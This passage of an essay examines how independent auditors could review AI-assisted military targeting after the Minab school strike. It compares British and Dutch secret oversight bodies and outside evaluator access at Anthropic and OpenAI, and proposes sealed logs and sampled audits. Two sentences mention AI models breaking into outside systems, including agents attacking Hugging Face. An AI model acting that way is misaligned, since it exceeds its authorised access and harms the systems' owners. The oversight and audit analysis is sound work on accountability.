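| Did anyone use AI on this target, and at which step? | Staff put the site into Maven, and it emerged among the recommended targets for the first day. Which AI models processed it is unknown. | Officials from the internal investigation, speaking anonymously in the Los Angeles Times | The system log for the site, with the version of each model |
| Did its output change the decision? | Not established. The wrong database entry could have led to the strike without AI, but some staff relied on Maven to catch stale data. | The same officials | The list of candidates before and after Maven processed it, a record of what the screen showed, and a replay with the entry corrected |
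| Did a person check effectively? | Almost certainly not. The classification stayed wrong, and no civilian harm specialist reviewed the site. | The UN mission and journalists, from satellite images and the school's visible features; the officials, on the missing review | The target record, with the date of each review and approval, and the investigators' interviews |
| Was the system reliable enough for lawful use? | Unknown. One failure gives no error rate, and nobody has shown that Maven malfunctioned. Palantir denies that its software was at fault. | No outsider has had the evidence to answer this | Maven's test results and specifications, and an audit of the other targets from the first day |

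## Can outsiders be given access without exposing military secrets?

The records that could establish Maven's role in the Minab strike are classified, and the Pentagon has legitimate reasons to protect most of them. But letting a reviewer with a security clearance read a file in a locked room is much less risky than publishing it, and several of the usual objections to outside access apply to publication rather than to this kind of review.

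### What an enemy could learn

A target record can reveal how the military got its information. If it quotes a phone call, the reader learns that someone is tapping the phone. If it includes an agent's description of a meeting of three people, the enemy may be able to work out who the agent is.

Reviewers also attract attackers. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, disclosed two security incidents from 2026 (METR, 2026). In March, attackers stole an access key for public AI models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but a body that held targeting files would interest far more capable attackers.

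Reviewers can pass the same background checks as military staff and read secret files on the military's own computers, without keeping copies. Evaluators of AI models already accept similar limits. METR, for example, restricts most of its services to approved devices and lets researchers view records only from models they are authorised to see (METR, 2026).

Twenty reviewers would add only 0.02 percent to the more than 100,000 people who use Maven, but that figure somewhat understates the risk, because few of those users can see the most sensitive intelligence. If only 50 people know about a source, five reviewers would increase that number by 10 percent. For such files, the military could replace the source's identity with a code and a reliability grade and let only the chief reviewer ask for more, though some extra risk of a leak would remain.

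An enemy could also exploit the software's weaknesses. If an audit revealed that the image model misses most vehicles in snow, the enemy would move its vehicles in snow. If it revealed that the software gives heavy weight to radio signals, the enemy could put a transmitter beside a school to make the school look like a target.

Some error rates are safer to publish than others. An enemy benefits from knowing how often the software misses a tank, but much less from knowing how often it marks a civilian car as military. The military could publish a yearly average error rate for civilian cars and keep the breakdown by weather and terrain secret. An average can still hide terrible results in one place, and the public would have to trust the reviewers to notice.

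### Would commanders hesitate?

If outsiders had to approve each strike, the delay could get people killed. *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making* (Waldman and Paradis, 2022) describes a 2018 battle at Deir al-Zour in Syria, where 40 American troops defeated 500 attackers with heavy air support. Nobody would want a reviewer to clear each bomb in such a battle. Reviewing a strike afterwards doesn't delay it, but does take up the time of staff who may be busy with the next day's targets. Interviews could wait a week or two, until the people involved have a quieter shift.

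The worry about overcautious commanders is harder to answer. A commander who expects outside reviewers to question every strike may refuse one that would have saved a platoon, and the reviewers would never see that mistake because they would have no strike to review. Supporters of audits can't dismiss this effect, because they are counting on a milder version of it. Waldman and Paradis argue that people take more care to follow rules when they are certain someone will check.

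Two measures might limit the damage. Reviewers could read a sample of the requests that commanders turned down, including cases where friendly troops then died. The law could also keep audit findings out of disciplinary cases unless they contain evidence of a crime, much as air accident investigators try to prevent the next crash rather than assign blame. Nobody knows how much hesitation would remain, but the military could measure it by comparing how often commanders refuse requests before and after the audits begin.

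Officers also object that people without combat experience would be judging them. Reviewers don't need that experience to see that an image is seven years old or that the approver had the file open for nine seconds. But judging whether an officer should have waited for a second drone requires someone who has faced that choice, so each review team should include a person with targeting experience who never worked for the command in question.

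Veterans are as prone to hindsight bias as civilians. Reviewers can reduce it by reading the file as it stood before the strike and writing down their judgement before they learn the result. The objection still applies in close cases where experienced officers disagree about how much civilian harm was acceptable. Reviewers should report those cases as disagreements, not errors.

### Secret reviewers in Britain and the Netherlands

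Several democracies already let independent reviewers see highly secret work. Three of these bodies have different powers:

| Body | What it can see | What it can publish | What it can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigatory Powers Commissioner (Britain) | Documents and systems of agencies that use surveillance powers | A yearly report, from which the prime minister may remove passages | Its judges can refuse surveillance warrants |
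| Afghanistan inquiry (Britain) | Documents and witnesses, by legal order if necessary | A report, plus summaries or redacted transcripts of closed hearings | Courts can punish people who defy its orders, but it can't convict anyone |
| Review Committee on the Intelligence and Security Services (Netherlands) | Files and computer systems of both intelligence services | Public reports, with secret appendices for members of parliament | Its complaints department can order a service to end an investigation or delete data |

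Britain's Commissioner is a senior judge who oversees phone tapping and other surveillance, but not air strikes. Before intrusive surveillance starts, a minister usually needs one of the Commissioner's judges to approve the warrant. In an emergency the surveillance can begin at once, and a judge reviews it within three working days. When the judges carry out inspections, the law forbids them to jeopardise operations or unduly impede the armed forces. A reviewer of targeting could work under the same rule.

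Reviewers who are entitled to see everything may still not know where to look. MI5, the domestic security service, had known since 2016 that it might be storing intercepted data without the required safeguards, but it did not tell the Commissioner until February 2019. The Commissioner called its handling of the data "undoubtedly unlawful" and warned that his office would need more assurance than usual before approving MI5's warrants. He could put pressure on MI5 because it constantly needed new warrants. A reviewer who reads files only after a strike has no comparable approval to withhold.

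The public learned of the Commissioner's criticism in June 2019 through a lawsuit by the campaign group Liberty.

In 2016 the Dutch committee published a report on what the country's military intelligence service contributes to targeting. Its complaints department can give binding orders, and in 2022 it ordered the two intelligence services to delete five large datasets that they had kept for too long. A reviewer with similar power over targeting could order the correction of a database entry that still describes a school as a barracks, without having to rule on a past strike.

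### Britain's Afghanistan inquiry

The Afghanistan inquiry comes closest to an outside investigation of secret military killings. The inquiry, led by the senior judge Sir Charles Haddon-Cave, has been examining whether British special forces unlawfully killed people during night raids between 2010 and 2013. In 2024 it ordered a serving minister, Johnny Mercer, to name the people who had told him about the allegations.

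The inquiry excludes the press, the bereaved families and the families' lawyers from its closed hearings. Its own lawyers question the witnesses, many of whom have code names, and it later publishes what it can.

In December 2025, the UK's Afghanistan inquiry released the evidence of a former senior special forces officer known as N1466. He had compared the number of people killed in raids with the number of weapons found, and the mismatch worried him. He testified that in 2011 he had raised this with the head of special forces, who ordered a review of tactics instead of calling the military police. The public could read this without learning the officer's name.

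N1466's comparison was in effect a simple audit of reports that the headquarters already had. An outsider with access to those reports could have made it in 2011, but it took more than 14 years to become public. The closed sessions also disadvantage the families, who may know facts that contradict a witness but can't suggest questions about testimony they aren't allowed to hear.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

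AI companies have tried something similar by contract. In September 2026, after AI models had repeatedly broken into outside systems, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have.

Anthropic started by giving six staff from METR, an outside evaluator, company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The six can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic may share design details after internal approval, and that METR's other researchers can't see the team's work.

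Anthropic can't veto what the METR team publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The company's reasons for not publishing everything resemble those a defence ministry might give. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

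OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. In November it signed agreements with METR and three other groups. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of access to source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases the company approves who joins the research teams and chooses which employees they may speak to. The evaluators also can't read internal staff messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

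Under an unusual interview rule, Apollo Research, one of the four groups, can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can also report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. In his post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but points out that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

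In an earlier project, separate from the six embedded staff, METR was willing to contradict Anthropic even though it depended on the company for access. It studied about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

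Readers could not check METR's reasoning, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details could have given other developers a roadmap for going faster.

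Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. She is writing about AI companies, but her point applies at least as much to targeting, where even more of the evidence would stay secret.

### What a military could copy

The right to describe what is missing would carry over well to military reviews. A reviewer could write that a redacted passage was essential to the findings on three strikes, without revealing what was in it. This is much better than ordinary secrecy, where readers can't tell a harmless cut from a decisive one. It is also better than some earlier contracts in the AI industry. For a June 2026 evaluation of an OpenAI model, METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish.

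Apollo's interview rule could be useful too. If an analyst told a reviewer that everyone in the headquarters expected Maven to flag old data, the command could confirm this, or the reviewer could report that the command had declined to confirm a statement about training. But a list of approved interviewees would be dangerous, because at Minab the command could have left out the analyst who noticed changes at the site in 2019.

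Companies have also discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight*. If a military did the same, a soldier would be much less likely to criticise a commander with one of the commander's staff in the room.

Other parts of the arrangement would not transfer:

- Anthropic keeps customer data from its evaluators. If the customer is a military, that data is what an assessor of targeting most needs.
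- The companies chose their evaluators and agreed to the terms voluntarily. A defence ministry could end a voluntary arrangement as soon as it produced an embarrassing result, so a military reviewer would need a right of access in law.
- A company mostly decides about its own secrets. A target record may contain intelligence from another agency or an ally, whose consent the command would also need.
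- Someone who reveals a trade secret may face a lawsuit, but someone who reveals military secrets may go to prison. Reviewers might therefore be afraid to criticise a redaction unless the law told them exactly what they could say.

Funding is another difference, because a legislature could fund a military reviewer directly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays for the evaluators it is bringing in from the consultancy Accenture, but considers pooled or government funding better.

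An access arrangement would have to provide enough reviewers. OpenAI gave three outside researchers six days on site to investigate its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Mother Jones. There was so much material that the researchers gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers. Reviewers of a large air campaign could easily end up doing the same, and would then be relying on one AI system to check another.

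### How to seal a log without publishing it

A reviewer who reads a log a year after a strike needs to know that nobody has altered it since. The military can let the reviewer check this by publishing a digital fingerprint of each day's log, which is a string of 64 characters that a standard program computes from the log. The same log always produces the same string, but changing a single character in the log produces a completely different one. Nobody can reconstruct the log from the string.

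Suppose an analyst opens an image at 09:16:40 and accepts the software's label nine seconds later. At midnight, the military publishes the fingerprint of that day's log. A year later, a cleared reviewer recomputes the log's fingerprint in a secure room and compares it with the published one. The fingerprints below are invented and shortened to eight characters.

| Version of the log | Entry for the approval | Fingerprint | Result |
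|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed on the day | 09:16:49, label accepted | 7c1f09ae | Published |
| Unchanged a year later | 09:16:49, label accepted | 7c1f09ae | Match |
| Altered to look like a longer check | 09:26:49, label accepted | b803d25f | No match |

An enemy learns almost nothing from the published fingerprint, provided that the military publishes one every day, whether or not it carried out strikes. However, an enemy might guess the whole text of a very short log, such as "no activity", and test the guess against the fingerprint. To prevent this, the software should add a long random string to each log before it calculates the fingerprint.

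The reviewer can check a single log entry without seeing the others. The software can fingerprint every entry separately, then repeatedly combine the fingerprints in pairs until only one is left to publish. In a log of 1,024 entries, a reviewer needs just ten other fingerprints to check an entry against the published one. A military could use this to show a judge the approval of one strike and nothing else from that day.

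A match proves that nobody changed the log after the military published the fingerprint, but not that the log was true or complete. Someone could have made a false entry that afternoon, or changed a real one before midnight. Sealing the log every minute would leave less time for changes but wouldn't prevent false entries. The log would also omit anything the software never recorded.

A fingerprint also can't bring back a deleted log. According to the BBC's Panorama programme, British special forces permanently deleted an unknown amount of data from a server in 2016, although military police had told them to preserve it. With published fingerprints, the police could have shown that particular records had existed, but they still couldn't have read them. An encrypted copy held by another institution, such as a court, would solve that problem.

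To check whether a strike log is complete, a reviewer has to compare it with records that other people keep for other reasons. Supply staff, for example, count the bombs and missiles they hand out. If they issued 1,460 and got 20 back, the log should account for 1,440. If it accounts for only 1,420, someone has to explain the 20 missing from the log.

### Auditing strikes as a matter of routine

Waldman and Paradis proposed automatic audits after The New York Times reported that American forces in Syria had often bypassed the normal targeting process by calling their attacks self-defence. One Air Force officer told the newspaper that such strikes made up about 80 percent of American sorties by late 2018. In 2017 special forces arranged an attack on the Tabqa Dam directly with a bomber crew, although the dam was reportedly on a no-strike list. Staff at the operations centre in Qatar, which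 was supposed to run the air war, did not know about the attack beforehand.

Under the proposal, any strike that bypassed the normal process would trigger an independent audit, which would be stricter the more steps the unit had skipped. Troops could still call for help in an emergency, but they would know that the strike would be audited. The audits would also show over time which partner forces give reliable information.

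There is good evidence for reading individual files as well as reviewing procedures. In May 2021 the Pentagon's inspector general concluded that Central Command had followed its procedures for strikes. Seven months later the New York Times published a scathing account of the command's own civilian casualty assessments, which the paper had obtained by suing.

The proposal doesn't specify who would do the audits. If 80 percent of strikes trigger an audit, the auditors will be overwhelmed. The strikes that most need an audit may also have the worst records. A Rand study cited in the proposal found that the team tracking civilian harm received much less video of self-defence strikes than of preplanned ones.

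AI targeting adds a third problem, because a strike can follow the process and still be wrong. The Minab school was on a prepared target list. Auditors who looked only for skipped steps might have missed it, unless they counted the optional vetting as a step. Auditors therefore need to review ordinary strikes too, but a sample is enough.

### A plan for 1,000 strikes

The following arrangement assumes an audit office that answers to the legislature, has its own budget, and is led by someone the government can't dismiss. All the results are invented.

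1. The command gives every strike a number and sends the audit office a complete list each day, with a fingerprint of the logs. The office compares the list with the munitions records.
2. The office selects the cases. It takes every strike with a warning sign, including a skipped check or a credible report of civilian deaths. Suppose there are 60 of these. It then draws 300 of the other 940 at random, using the numbers from a public lottery that takes place after the list is final, so neither the command nor the auditors can steer the choice.
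3. Pairs of cleared reviewers read the files inside a military building. One member of each pair has targeting experience and the other has a background in law or data analysis. If the software proposed a target that they judge to be wrong, an engineer tries to replay the recommendation.
4. A different pair rereads 40 of the files without knowing the first pair's conclusions. The office publishes how often they agreed. This partly answers Cotra's objection, because outsiders could see whether the judgements are at least consistent.
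5. Six months after the last strike, the office publishes its totals. It leaves out the sources, the software's settings and the conditions in which it fails.

If a pair needs three days for each strike with a warning sign and half a day for each of the others, the first reading takes 330 working days. Six pairs could finish it in 11 weeks. For a campaign of 13,000 strikes, the random sample could stay about the same size, but there might be 780 strikes with warning signs, which would take 2,340 days. The whole audit would then take about 11 pairs a year. That is 22 people, compared with the more than 160 whom the Pentagon had once hired for civilian harm work.

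Suppose the reviewers find nine wrong targets among the 60 strikes with warning signs and six in the random sample of 300. That 2 percent rate in the sample suggests about 19 wrong targets among the other 940 strikes, and about 28 in total. Because of chance in the sample, the true total could be from about 18 to 46.

The office should also publish how many of the wrong targets came from software, but readers should interpret that number cautiously. If software proposed 200 of the 300 targets in the random sample and five of the six wrong ones, its error rate would be 2.5 percent, compared with 1 percent for people. With so few errors, chance could easily explain the difference, though several years of audits might show whether it is real.

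Families of civilians killed in a strike need more specific information than a total. The office could tell them what the military thought it was attacking, whether it was wrong, and whether software had proposed the target. The enemy already knows where and when the bomb fell, so the office would usually have to withhold only the intelligence behind any mistake.

### What happens when the military refuses?

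The command will sometimes refuse to hand over a file, and some of those refusals will be justified. For each refusal, a named official should have to give the audit office a written reason within a week. A judge with a security clearance could then read the file and decide within a month whether the reviewers may see all of it, a redacted version or nothing.

The published results should also show how much the withheld files could change the error rate. Suppose the command withholds 15 of the 300 randomly chosen files, and the reviewers find six wrong targets among the 285 they can read. The error rate in the sample is 2 percent if all 15 withheld strikes were sound and 7 percent if all 15 were wrong. The office would publish both rates, which mean about 28 to 75 wrong targets across the whole campaign, before allowing for chance. Publishing the higher rate would give a command that believed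 its withheld strikes were sound a reason to let a reviewer check them.

A law could also impose a financial penalty, such as a cut to the defence secretary's travel budget if the command withholds more than 5 percent of the files after the judge has ruled against it. In the United States, the government might still argue that the Constitution gives the president control over military secrets, and courts have usually deferred to such claims. In that case, the audit office couldn't force the command to hand over the files, but it could publish how many were withheld.
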